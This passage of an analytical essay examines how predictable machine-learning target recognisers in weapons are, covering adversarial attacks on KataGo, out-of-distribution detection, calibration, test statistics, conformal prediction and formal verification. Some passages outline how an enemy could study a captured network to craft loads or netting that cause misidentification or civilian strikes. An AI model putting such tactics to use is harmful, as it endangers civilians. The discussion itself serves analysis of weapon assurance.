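The best-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. Programs have played it far better than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. KataGo misjudges groups of its own stones that form a ring, and the second program learned to surround and capture them. This worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before each move. One of the researchers then learned to do it without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

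KataGo's designers had not known about this weakness. An enormous number of games against strong opponents had not revealed it, because a strong opponent has no reason to play that way. KataGo's wins against ordinary players remained highly predictable, but so was its loss to somebody who knew about the rings.

The fault was difficult to repair. KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training, a method known as adversarial training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers then trained an existing attacking program further against the repaired version of December 2023, and it won 65 per cent of games with another ring attack. The developer added positions from the new attacks in February 2024. Another attacker, which built a larger and more oblong ring, won 56 per cent of its games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo examined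 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also found a quite different attack, in which KataGo gives its opponent two stones.

After the repairs, the attackers won less often than against the original program, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But even after two rounds of repair, the developer could not have told a user that the weakness was gone.

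An enemy would find it harder to attack a weapon this way. The attacking programs trained by playing against KataGo, in a game where every move is exact and losing has no consequences. An army can keep its network secret, and a pattern of paint or netting meant to fool it has to work in mud, in rain and from several angles. But munitions sometimes fail to explode. If an enemy recovers one and manages to extract the network, they can test it on as many pictures of their own vehicles as they like, much as the researchers ran game after game against KataGo.

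An adversary might look for netting that lowers a tank's score below the weapon's threshold for attack, or for a load that raises a lorry's score above it. He could use the load to make the attacker waste munitions on decoys, or to draw a strike onto civilians and film the result. Once he has parked a lorry with such a load, he can be almost certain that the next munition to detect it will strike it. The commander who launches that munition still thinks the risk of a civilian strike is 19 per cent.

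### Asking the engineers

Most of these gaps in knowledge are much older than machine learning. Commanders have always known less about their weapons than the makers, who have not known the battlefields where the weapons would be used. Enemies have always known best where their own tanks are, and they have long taken captured weapons apart to learn how they work.

When a weapon follows a written rule, though, a commander can close part of the gap by asking its engineers. A call to the engineers of the radar-hunting weapon could have saved the harbour radar. If he asks the makers of a learned recogniser how it will classify loaded lorries in snow, they have no written rule to consult. They can search their old test results, but if these contain no such lorries, they have to run a new test, and the answer may arrive after the attack even if his question was clear.

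Learning also reduces the designers' advantage over an enemy who has captured a copy of the weapon. Designers who write a rule already know everything the enemy has to work out about it. Designers who train a network have the training data and probably more computers than the enemy, but both sides have to experiment to find out how the network treats a particular vehicle. The enemy can experiment with the real vehicles, on the real ground and in current weather.

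## Whether a weapon can signal that it is outside its competence

The commander on the supply road could not have learned in time that the recogniser makes mistakes with loaded lorries. But the munition's software could compare its camera's pictures of the lorries with the pictures it was trained on, and raise an alarm before the munition dived if they were too different. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. It could prevent some errors that nobody foresaw, provided that the alarm goes off for the right pictures and a useful response is still possible.

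### Turning scores into confidence

Most recognisers already produce a number that looks like such a signal. Suppose the munition's network chooses between tank, lorry and car. Its last layer gives each class a raw score z, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K)),

where K is the number of classes. The largest share serves as the network's confidence. The table gives invented scores for two pictures, one of a tank and one of a combine harvester, which is not among the network's classes.

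| Picture | Score for tank | Score for lorry | Score for car | Confidence in "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| Combine harvester | 2 | −1 | −2 | 94% |

The harvester gets a lower score for "tank" than the real tank does, but a higher confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so the confidence measures how far "tank" is ahead of the alternatives, not how well the picture fits any of them. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the munition would dive on both.

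### Confidence far from the training data

In a common type of network, this overconfidence can be as extreme as possible. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks that set negative totals to zero between layers, as the munition's recogniser does. Such a network divides all possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the scores change linearly with the input.

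If every number in an input is multiplied by a factor α, the input stays in one region once α is large enough, and the gap between the highest score and the next then grows in proportion to α. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), so a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent, a gap of 4 gives 98 per cent, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 per cent. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a very mild condition, the confidence approaches 100 per cent as α grows for almost any starting input.

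The proof doesn't apply directly to pictures, because no pixel can be brighter than white, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They scaled up random noise until the networks were 99.9 per cent confident, then cut the values back to the range allowed in a picture. Ordinary networks were still more than 95 per cent confident about nearly all of these pictures. Even without scaling, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 80 per cent on pictures of house numbers, compared with 95 per cent on its own test photographs.

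Designers can prevent a network from becoming arbitrarily confident about inputs far from its training data. Hein and colleagues showed that if a network's scores fade with distance from stored examples, the probabilities it assigns to the classes become equal for inputs far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class also prevents this overconfidence.

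However, a munition is more likely to encounter an unfamiliar tractor than random noise. Hein and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network to report low confidence on noise, and the average fell from 83 per cent to 10, the lowest possible with ten classes. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection showing other objects, its confidence stayed at 76 per cent.

### Calibration and how it fails

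Confidence can still be informative on familiar pictures if it matches how often the network is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network calibrated if, for example, 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure how far a network departs from this, testers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

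ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a network makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 540 are right, and 400 with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 240 are right. Its accuracy is 0.90 in one bin and 0.60 in the other, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

On average, its confidence is wrong by 7 percentage points.

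Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were more accurate than older ones but often overconfident. Once a network gets nearly all its training pictures right, training can still improve its measured performance by raising its confidence. A correction called temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, which the developers choose using pictures kept out of training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this correction doesn't affect accuracy. Dividing the scores in the table by 2 would lower the tank's confidence to 63 per cent and the harvester's to 74. Neither would now pass the threshold, but the network would still be more confident that the harvester is a tank than that the real tank is.

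A recogniser can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell tanks from other vehicles. About 2 per cent of the vehicles in the munition's box are tanks, so a recogniser that gave every vehicle a 2 per cent chance of being a tank would be perfectly calibrated there but useless for finding one.

Calibration can fail in conditions unlike those in testing. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. As the distortion grew, the networks became less accurate and their confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted pictures, but its calibration error rose significantly under strong distortion. Averaging the outputs of separately trained networks worked better under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.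 This is a good reason to run several networks on a munition if its computer has room, even though they share many mistakes. But the weapon's warning that it is outside its competence becomes less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where the operator most needs it.

### Two ways to raise an alarm

Some detectors use the network's outputs. The simplest flags any picture that the network classifies with confidence below a cut-off. Another kind, called energy-based, adds up e^z over all the classes and takes the logarithm, which preserves the overall level that softmax discards. This gives 4.2 for the tank in the table and 2.1 for the harvester, so a cut-off of 3 would accept the tank and flag the harvester.

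Other detectors use distance from the training examples. Before producing its scores, a network reduces each picture to a list of numbers called features, and similar pictures should have similar features. Suppose there are only two features, and the training tanks lie around the point (5, 1). A harvester at (2, 4) is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

away from them. With a cut-off of 2, the software would flag it. Some methods measure the distance to the nearest training examples. Others, based on the Mahalanobis distance, give more weight to a difference in a direction where the training examples vary little.

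The distance is only as reliable as the features used to measure it, and those features come from the same training that produced the recogniser's mistakes. If the network learned to respond to mud and a boxy outline, it could place a muddy tractor close to the tanks it was trained on and a real tank on unfamiliar ground far from them.

### How many unfamiliar pictures get through

To compare detectors, researchers usually set the cut-off so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures pass, then measure the percentage of unfamiliar ones that also pass. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) describes this as the probability that an unfamiliar example is classified as familiar. A perfect detector scores 0 per cent, and one that flags pictures at random scores 95 per cent.

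Detectors' results depend heavily on what the unfamiliar pictures show. *TriScore* (2026) tests detectors on classes left out of training, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests them on unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet's validation set, and *MARVEL* (2026) tests them on images of skin conditions.

| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Detector | Unfamiliar pictures accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
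| Six handwritten digits | The other digits | Softmax confidence | 12% | *TriScore* |
| Six classes of small photographs | The other four classes | Softmax confidence | 70% | *TriScore* |
| ImageNet photographs | Pictures from the same validation set | Best result from 21 detectors | 64% | *Fi-ImageNet-1k* |
| Skin conditions | Very different images | PASCL, a specially trained network | 1% | *MARVEL* |
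| Skin conditions | Conditions left out of training | PASCL | 95% | *MARVEL* |

PASCL almost never accepts an image of something quite different, but it does no better than chance at recognising that a skin condition was missing from its training. A munition faces much the same difficulty when it meets an unknown type of truck. Newer methods don't clearly solve this. Averaged over the four tests of this kind in *TriScore*, the best detector accepts 48 per cent of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 49 per cent for a nearest-neighbour method and 51 per cent for plain softmax confidence.

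Some of the measured failures come from faults in the tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* finds that cleaning up 11 older collections of unfamiliar pictures reduced the average acceptance rate from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent. But relying on those collections could badly mislead a buyer. The network that did best on other collections accepted 21 per cent of their unfamiliar pictures on average, but 65 per cent of those in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

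None of these figures comes from aerial pictures of military vehicles. *GEPC* (2026) does use radar images, but it treats open sea as familiar and ships as unfamiliar, which differ far more than a tank and a tractor do. Shaya's radar experiments are closer to the munition's problem. He trained networks on images of most vehicle types at the test angle, but gave them images of a few types only from angles at least 45 degrees away. The networks named those few correctly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had images at the test angle. They mostly mistook these few for types they had seen at that angle. A more complete library for other vehicles therefore made the networks more likely to misidentify the types with gaps. Shaya measured accuracy, not alarms, but an alarm based on similarity could fail for the same reason.

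The 95 per cent figure can also mislead an operator because researchers often choose the cut-off using the test pictures themselves, but a weapon's makers have to choose it before launch. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), which is about identifying radio transmitters, a task close to what a radar-hunting weapon does, separates the usual measure from the false acceptance rate in deployment.

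An average can also hide large differences between classes, a problem that *GHOST* (2025) says evaluations of such methods overlook. If the munition's software flagged all 4 tanks and 6 of the 200 civilian vehicles, it would accept 194 of the 204 vehicles, or 95 per cent. The munition could not attack any of the tanks, although the high average would make the alarm seem to have little effect on the mission.

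### Why no detector works everywhere

Better engineering may improve these results, but there are limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, no learning method is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be, even if it is given more and more familiar examples.

One obstacle is that different objects can produce the same image. At a distance, a tank and a harvester may both appear as the same small patch of warm pixels. If their images are identical, no detector can accept one and flag the other.

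The problem can remain even when familiar and unfamiliar pictures don't overlap. Suppose the training set contains tanks on grass but none in snow. Tanks in snow may belong to the familiar kind and be missing only by chance, or they may be something the recogniser can't handle. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so training produces the same detector, which must be wrong in one of them.

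Fang and colleagues show that a detector can be learnable under extra conditions, such as when the unfamiliar images clearly differ in both subject and style, which fits the good results on very different images. For a basic type of neural network, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible pictures has over 39,000 digits, so the result gives an engineer little reassurance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of the work, extends the limits to another common measure and concludes that "we should not expect a universally working OOD [out-of-distribution] detection algorithm."

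Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap alone does not make detection learnable, but show that it becomes learnable if a gap of at least some known width separates the familiar from the unfamiliar. A detector can then work by accepting only pictures within that distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar picture, but it also flags familiar ones until the training examples cover the whole familiar range. With ten features and ten steps along each, that could take 10 billion examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and standard tests have properties such as this gap. A munition's makers would have to show that pictures of tanks and tractors also have these properties.

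### A thousand sightings

Suppose a group of munitions makes 1,000 sightings, including 20 of unfamiliar objects. The detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of the familiar sightings and wrongly accepts 40 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, which is better than many of the results above.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sightings | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Unfamiliar sightings | 12 | 8 | 20 |

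Only 12 of the 61 alarms, or about one in five, are correct. Familiar sightings are so much more common than unfamiliar ones that false alarms outnumber correct ones, even though the detector flags a small share of the familiar sightings and a large share of the unfamiliar ones. If 200 of the 1,000 sightings were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 40 false alarms and 120 correct ones. Three in four alarms would then be correct, but the detector would miss 80 unfamiliar objects instead of 8.

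Most of these sightings wouldn't lead to a strike even without an alarm. If the recogniser classes a hatchback as a car, the munition ignores it whether or not the detector flags it. An unfamiliar object that the detector fails to flag is in danger only if the recogniser takes it for a tank. The important alarms are those on vehicles that match the target profile.

### What the munition can do next

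The munition can hold fire and continue its search, end its mission, or ask a person. To compare the first two, take the case where the true false-match rate is 3 per cent and the chance of striking a civilian vehicle is 60 per cent. Suppose the alarm flags 60 per cent of the false matches and 5 per cent of the tanks the recogniser correctly matches.

| Response to a flagged match | Civilian strike, tanks present | Tank strike, tanks present | Civilian strike, tanks gone |
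|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm fitted | 60% | 40% | 99.8% |
| Skip the vehicle and keep searching | 38% | 62% | 91% |
| End the mission | 24% | 38% | 40% |

Skipping flagged vehicles helps the army as well as the civilians, because the munition wastes its warhead less often. But if the tanks have gone, the munition keeps encountering civilian vehicles until one gets past both the recogniser and the detector. In that case, ending the mission protects civilians much better. However, it also means aborting 38 of every 100 missions when the tanks are present, and the munition still needs somewhere safe to land or explode. Nor can the munition abort after every alarm, because at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent it would examine only about 20 vehicles on average before aborting.

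Asking a person takes time and requires a working radio link. If one operator supervised ten munitions and reviewed every flagged sighting, he would get about 124 alarms in 30 minutes at the rates from the thousand sightings, or one every 15 seconds. Four in five would be false, so he could start dismissing them all. Sending him only the flagged matches would greatly reduce the load. He would still have to judge from the same few pixels the software uses, but he might have information it lacks, such as that the harvest has begun.

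When the enemy jams the link, the munition's request for a human decision reaches nobody, so the designers have to decide in advance what it does without an answer. If it strikes anyway, its warning that a target is unfamiliar offers no protection when supervision has failed. If it holds fire, the enemy can keep it from attacking by jamming the link and making the tanks look unfamiliar.

The munition can usually wait, but a ship's gun often can't. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last 3 kilometres in ten seconds, and holding fire may get the crew killed. A crew might reasonably let the gun fire on a flagged target that is flying straight at the ship far from any civilian air route. An alarm halfway through a strike also leaves little time to respond, since a diving munition may have only about three seconds to pull out. Kapusta and colleagues call failing safely in extreme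 battlefield conditions a critical challenge for military AI.

### Snow is easier to notice than a trick

A weak detector can still be good at detecting bad weather, because weather affects every picture. Suppose the munition has examined 50 vehicles. In familiar conditions it would be expected to raise two or three false alarms, and if alarms are independent, the chance of eight or more is only about 0.3 per cent. Now suppose snow makes every picture unfamiliar, and the detector accepts 64 per cent of them, like the best result in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. It would still raise about 18 alarms. The software could end the mission after the eighth, even though it could not reliably tell whether any individual vehicle was unfamiliar. Ten identical lorries parked together could produce ten alarms at once, so designers would need to allow for alarms that aren't independent. A thermometer or a weather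 report can add to the evidence, and nobody is trying to conceal the snow.

An enemy needs to alter only one vehicle to deceive the munition, so there may be no series of alarms to count. He can also choose the alteration to get past the detector. Popular Science describes researchers who used tape to make a Tesla read a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit as 85, and others who got a program to classify an apple as an iPod by sticking a paper label on it. Both changes were small and left most of the scene ordinary.

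Hein and colleagues compared accidental and deliberate unfamiliarity. At the usual 95 per cent setting, their ordinary network for handwritten digits accepted none of the random noise, but it accepted all of the noise pictures whose pixels they had adjusted to raise its confidence. Their CIFAR-10 networks show that protection against accidents may not carry over to deception. After training on random noise, one network accepted none of it but accepted 98 per cent of the adjusted noise. Training on adjusted noise reduced that to 1 per cent, but the network still accepted 59 per cent of real photographs altered to fool it.

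These attacks required full access to the network and control over every pixel, but an enemy may not need such subtle methods. A good inflatable tank looks like a real one in an image, so the weapon has nothing unfamiliar to flag.

The enemy can also exploit the alarm. If the munition skips flagged vehicles, the enemy can cover their tanks with strange netting. If it ends the mission at the first flagged match, they need only park one odd, tank-like object by the road. Ending the mission protects civilians best, but it is also the easiest response to abuse. An army may still accept losing some munitions this way, particularly near a town.

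### Errors that look familiar

These detectors can make some errors of learned perception less common. They are most useful when the whole scene has changed, or when an object is very different from anything in the training set. Testers can also investigate the images the detectors flag, if the munition transmits them before it explodes.

These detectors do little to catch mistakes on familiar images. The munition's tested false-match rate of 0.5 per cent came from ordinary civilian vehicles on ordinary ground, and a detector would probably not flag most of those. It might not flag the loaded lorries on the supply road either, because if the training set contained many of them, they are familiar vehicles that the network often misidentifies.

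A detector also cannot tell when the mix of traffic has changed if the individual vehicles look the same. On a test set with equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles, a recognition rate of 0.9 and a false-match rate of 0.005 mean that 99 per cent of matches are tanks. In the box, with 4 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, a full search would produce on average 3.6 correct matches and one false one, so only 78 per cent of matches would be tanks. Once the tanks leave, every match is false. In all three cases, each picture may closely resemble the training images, and the network may report the same confidence.

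The software can't raise an alarm about an object it never examines. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the standard measures don't reveal when an object-detection system fails to detect unfamiliar objects. A munition that doesn't detect an unfamiliar vehicle won't attack it. But if the munition is supposed to hold fire when people are nearby, it could kill someone it fails to detect under a tarpaulin beside the tank it attacks.

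Learned flight controllers need detectors of their own. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests these with the cut-off set so that they flag 95 per cent of abnormal moments. At that setting, the best detector also flags 38 per cent of normal moments, which would be about 23 false alarms a minute at one check a second. Designers could make the detector less sensitive, but the controller would then spend longer in unfamiliar conditions before anything intervened.

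## Stating predictability as a probability instead of a specified behaviour

Most of what engineers can promise about a learned system is that, under certain conditions, at most a certain share of cases will go wrong. A detector that flags 95 per cent of abnormal moments may still miss the one that matters. With a written rule, engineers can often promise a specific behaviour. For example, an engineer who knows the harbour radar's signal knows that the radar-hunting weapon will attack that radar.

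A complete statistical promise for the example munition might be that over dry fields in summer, at most 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles will match its target profile, with 95 per cent confidence. Without the conditions or the confidence level, the percentage means little. Kapusta and colleagues define assurance similarly, as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risks within its defined scope. They accept that nobody can show a system to be entirely free of risk. In practice, it is difficult to gather enough evidence to support a low percentage.

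### What a flawless test proves

Suppose testers show the munition's recogniser n civilian vehicles, and it mistakes none of them for a tank. Its false-match rate p could be zero, but a recogniser with a small positive rate could also have passed by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)^n. The testers look for the rate at which a flawless result would occur only one time in 20:

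(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a test of n comparisons produces no false matches, the testers give 3/n as an upper limit on the false-match rate, with 95 per cent confidence. If the rate were any higher, the test would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one false match.

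| Civilian vehicles tested without error | Upper limit on the false-match rate | Chance, at that limit, that at least one of 200 civilian vehicles would match |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1% |

A flawless test on 600 vehicles can't rule out a false-match rate of 0.5 per cent. The example munition has that rate, which gives it a 63 per cent chance of at least one false match in the box. Keeping that chance near 1 per cent requires a rate of about 0.005 per cent, which takes about 60,000 flawless independent tests to establish. At 200 vehicles per half-hour flight, that means 300 flights past vehicles that the testers have not used before. At that lower rate, with the four tanks present, the chance of striking a civilian vehicle would fall from 19 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

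To be likely to pass such a test, a recogniser needs an error rate much lower than the required one. A recogniser whose true error rate is exactly 0.005 per cent would get through 60,000 vehicles without error only one time in 20. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about one in 1.2 million. If testers allow a single error, they need about 95,000 vehicles to establish the same limit.

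The 95 per cent confidence is also easy to misread. It describes how often the test would catch a bad recogniser, and not how likely it is that a recogniser which passed is good. Suppose nine in ten of the recognisers that makers submit have a false-match rate of 0.5 per cent, and the tenth has a rate of 0.05 per cent. After a flawless test on 600 vehicles, the chance that a recogniser is one of the bad ones is

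0.9 × 0.995^600 / (0.9 × 0.995^600 + 0.1 × 0.9995^600) ≈ 0.38.

More than a third of the recognisers that pass would therefore have the higher rate. An army that buys from makers with a poor record needs longer tests.

### Choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee

Engineers can choose the threshold to make the error rate low, instead of measuring the rate at a fixed threshold. Conformal prediction does this using only the ranking of scores. Suppose the engineers run the recogniser on 19,999 civilian vehicles that were absent from its training data. They record each vehicle's score for "tank" and set the munition to match only objects that score higher than every one of these vehicles. The munition then encounters one more civilian vehicle.

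The method assumes that the vehicles are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have turned up in any other order. If so, each of the 20,000 vehicles is equally likely to have the highest score, and the chance that the new one exceeds the threshold is at most

1/20,000 = 0.005 per cent.

This argument requires no understanding of the network and works whether the network is good or bad, but with a bad network the munition misses more tanks. If one of the 19,999 vehicles is a tractor with a score of 0.99, the threshold rises to 0.99 and most real tanks may score below it.

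The method needs only a third as many vehicles as the flawless test because its guarantee is weaker. The 0.005 per cent is an average over all the sets of vehicles that the engineers might have collected. With the set they did collect, there is a 37 per cent chance that the munition's true rate is higher. The flawless test limits the corresponding risk to 5 per cent.

In its usual form, conformal prediction returns a set of labels, such as "tank or lorry", that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. An army could let the munition strike only when the set contains "tank" and nothing else. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the guarantee as marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases but not necessarily for each kind of case. It may therefore hold for the traffic as a whole but fail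 badly for loaded lorries. If the only labels are tank, lorry and car, no set can contain the right answer for the combine harvester, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### When conditions differ from the test

Exchangeability fails when the vehicles in the box come from a different mix than the vehicles in the test. A simple formula limits the damage. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves it for software that decides when to end a long calculation, but the reasoning applies equally to a recogniser. If the guarantee holds with probability 1 − α in the old conditions, it holds in the new ones with probability at least

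1 − α − ρ,

where ρ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event.

For the munition, α is 0.00005. If 1 per cent of the traffic in the box consists of vehicles unlike any in the test, ρ is 0.01, and the guaranteed limit on the false-match rate rises from 0.005 per cent to 1.005 per cent, about 200 times as high. The chance of at least one false match among 200 vehicles could then be as high as 87 per cent. The true figure may be much lower, because the formula allows for the worst case, in which every unfamiliar vehicle matches. But a very small guaranteed rate holds only if the conditions are almost exactly the same as in the test, and relying on it requires knowing that they are.

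If engineers know how the mix has changed, they can correct for it. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to test cases that are more common in the new conditions, and the same idea corrects an ordinary error rate. Loaded lorries made up half of the traffic on the supply road but a tenth of the testers' vehicles, so each lorry in the test should count five times and each other vehicle about 0.56 times. This raises the false-match rate from the handbook's 0.5 per cent to 2.1 per cent, or about four false matches in 200 vehicles, as the testers' full results implied. The correction is valid if the proportions are known and the lorries look the same as before. It can't help with a kind of vehicle that never appeared in the test, because there are no examples to weight.

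Recent work tries to rely on less knowledge. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) sets a limit on the loss of coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the right label) by comparing the system's scores in old conditions with its scores on unlabelled data from new ones. A scout drone could collect such pictures over the munition's search area, but the army would need time to analyse them. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives similar limits for a restricted kind of shift and uses the network's own guesses as labels for the new pictures. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the method recovered some of the lost coverage but returned larger sets. A munition that used it would more often get the answer "tank or lorry" and hold fire.

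*C-GRPO* (2026) tested a guarantee of this kind on a language model. It calibrated the model on school mathematics problems, aiming for 88 per cent coverage, then tested it on increasingly different questions, including difficult science ones. Coverage stayed above the lower limit that the paper's theorem predicted for each shift in the questions. This supports the theorem, but the limit falls as the questions differ more from the calibration problems, so staying above it is a much weaker result than keeping 88 per cent coverage. None of these results concerns aerial pictures of vehicles.

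### Proving every case

For some properties, engineers can use formal verification instead of statistics. This is a mathematical proof that every input to a neural network within a stated range leads to an acceptable output. It is the closest a learned system comes to the guarantee that a written rule allows.

For example, suppose a tiny network takes two pixels, x and y, each with a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. The middle layer computes max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), and the score is their sum. Each of these two values lies between 0 and 0.2, so the score cannot exceed 0.4. If the threshold for a match is 0.8, the engineers have proved, without testing any pictures, that none in this range will match.

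If the threshold were 0.3, this rough calculation would not be enough, even though the score never exceeds 0.2. The calculation ignores the fact that the two middle values can't both be above zero at once. To complete the proof, the engineers would have to treat the cases where x is larger and where y is larger separately. A network with 300 such units could have up to 2^300 cases, so practical methods depend on discarding most of them without examining each one.

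In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks with 300 units each, taken from a prototype system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. They proved that the networks they checked would never advise that there was no conflict when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. Their method also found an input that violated another property, which lets developers fix the fault before anyone flies.

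The scope of that proof depends on the inputs. Each of those networks receives five numbers: a distance, two angles and two speeds. An engineer can therefore write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range for each number, but nobody can define "bus" that way for an image of 16,384 pixels. Engineers can instead take one picture of a bus and try to prove that changing every pixel by up to two brightness levels won't produce a match. A successful proof would rule out the flickering near the threshold for that picture. It would cover up to 5^16,384 variations of the picture, but not a picture of the same bus taken from 50 metres further along the road.

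Formal verification suits a small flight controller or collision-avoidance system much better than a recogniser. Even for those systems, a proof about the network doesn't cover a sensor that reports the wrong distance. A weapon can combine formal and statistical assurance, for instance a proven minimum height before the final dive and a statistical limit on false matches.

### What the testers have to assume

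In the 3/n formula, n is the number of independent trials, which can be smaller than the number of pictures. Suppose the 600 pictures show only 20 vehicles, 30 times each, and the recogniser mistakes a given vehicle either in every picture or in none. The test then has only 20 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 14 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. Real pictures of one vehicle are less alike than this example assumes, but testers who film only a few lorries still learn much less than the number of pictures suggests.

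The trials must also represent the conditions of use. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that seldom jams in a laboratory, jams more often in a temperate forest and jams most often in a sandy desert, so no single probability describes its reliability. Similarly, the overall limit for the munition may not hold in a condition that the testers hardly sampled. If only 600 of the 60,000 flawless trials took place over snow, the limit for snow is still 0.5 per cent. Establishing a limit of 0.005 per cent for each combination of five kinds of ground and four seasons would take 1.2 million vehicles.

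Soldiers know that sand jams rifles, so they can expect jams in a new desert and clean their weapons more often. The munition's testers, however, have to guess which conditions to test separately.

The formula for the limit assumes that vehicles arrive by chance, but an enemy can choose which ones to send. Suppose that one civilian load in a million looks like a tank to the network. A test on 60,000 vehicles would then very likely show no errors, and the limit of 0.005 per cent would be correct for ordinary traffic. But if an enemy discovered that load and put it on a lorry, the chance of the munition mistaking that lorry for a tank would be close to 100 per cent.

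The limit applies only to the recogniser that the testers used, so a maker who retrains it every month might have to repeat the 300 flights each time.

### A low rate and a particular van

Even when all these assumptions hold, a limit on the false-match rate doesn't determine who will be struck. A rate of one in 20,000 could mean that every civilian vehicle faces the same very small risk, depending on the light and the angle. It could also mean that 19,999 vehicles never match and one, a plumber's van with pipes on the roof, always does. The second case is possible because the network is deterministic. The test can't distinguish between the two cases if each vehicle appears only once.

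The rate alone isn't enough to calculate how likely a particular match is to be correct, because that also depends on the mix of traffic. At a rate of 0.005 per cent, 99.7 per cent of matches in the original box would be tanks, but none would be once the tanks had left.

This matters legally because some rules concern the individual target. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks when the legal status of the person or object is in doubt, and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A commander can use a low false-match rate as evidence when deciding whether to launch, but not to settle a doubt about the plumber's van, because at launch he doesn't know that the munition will meet the van.

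Limits on a rate are more useful for decisions about many launches. Suppose an army plans 1,000 launches into boxes with 200 civilian vehicles and no tanks left in them. At the limit of 0.005 per cent, it should expect about ten strikes on civilian vehicles, compared with about 630 at 0.5 per cent. The army can't tell from either figure whose vehicles will be hit, but the difference would matter a great deal to it if it cares about civilians.

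### The ICRC's doubt about swarms

In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC questions whether probabilities are enough for a commander. It writes that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, and that people can know their performance only as probability distributions tied to the conditions they anticipate. The ICRC finds it "difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects" in such cases, or could direct the weapon and limit its effects as the law requires. It concludes that such weapons, if based on machine learning, would probably be unlawful in themselves. The ICRC kept the passage when it reissued the paper in March 2026.

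If this argument applied to probabilities in general, it would rule out every weapon, since nobody can know with certainty what any weapon will do. The ICRC doesn't seem to go that far. Elsewhere in the same paper, it asks that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty" and tells them to consider the risk of error or malfunction. Those requirements make sense only if some uncertainty is acceptable.

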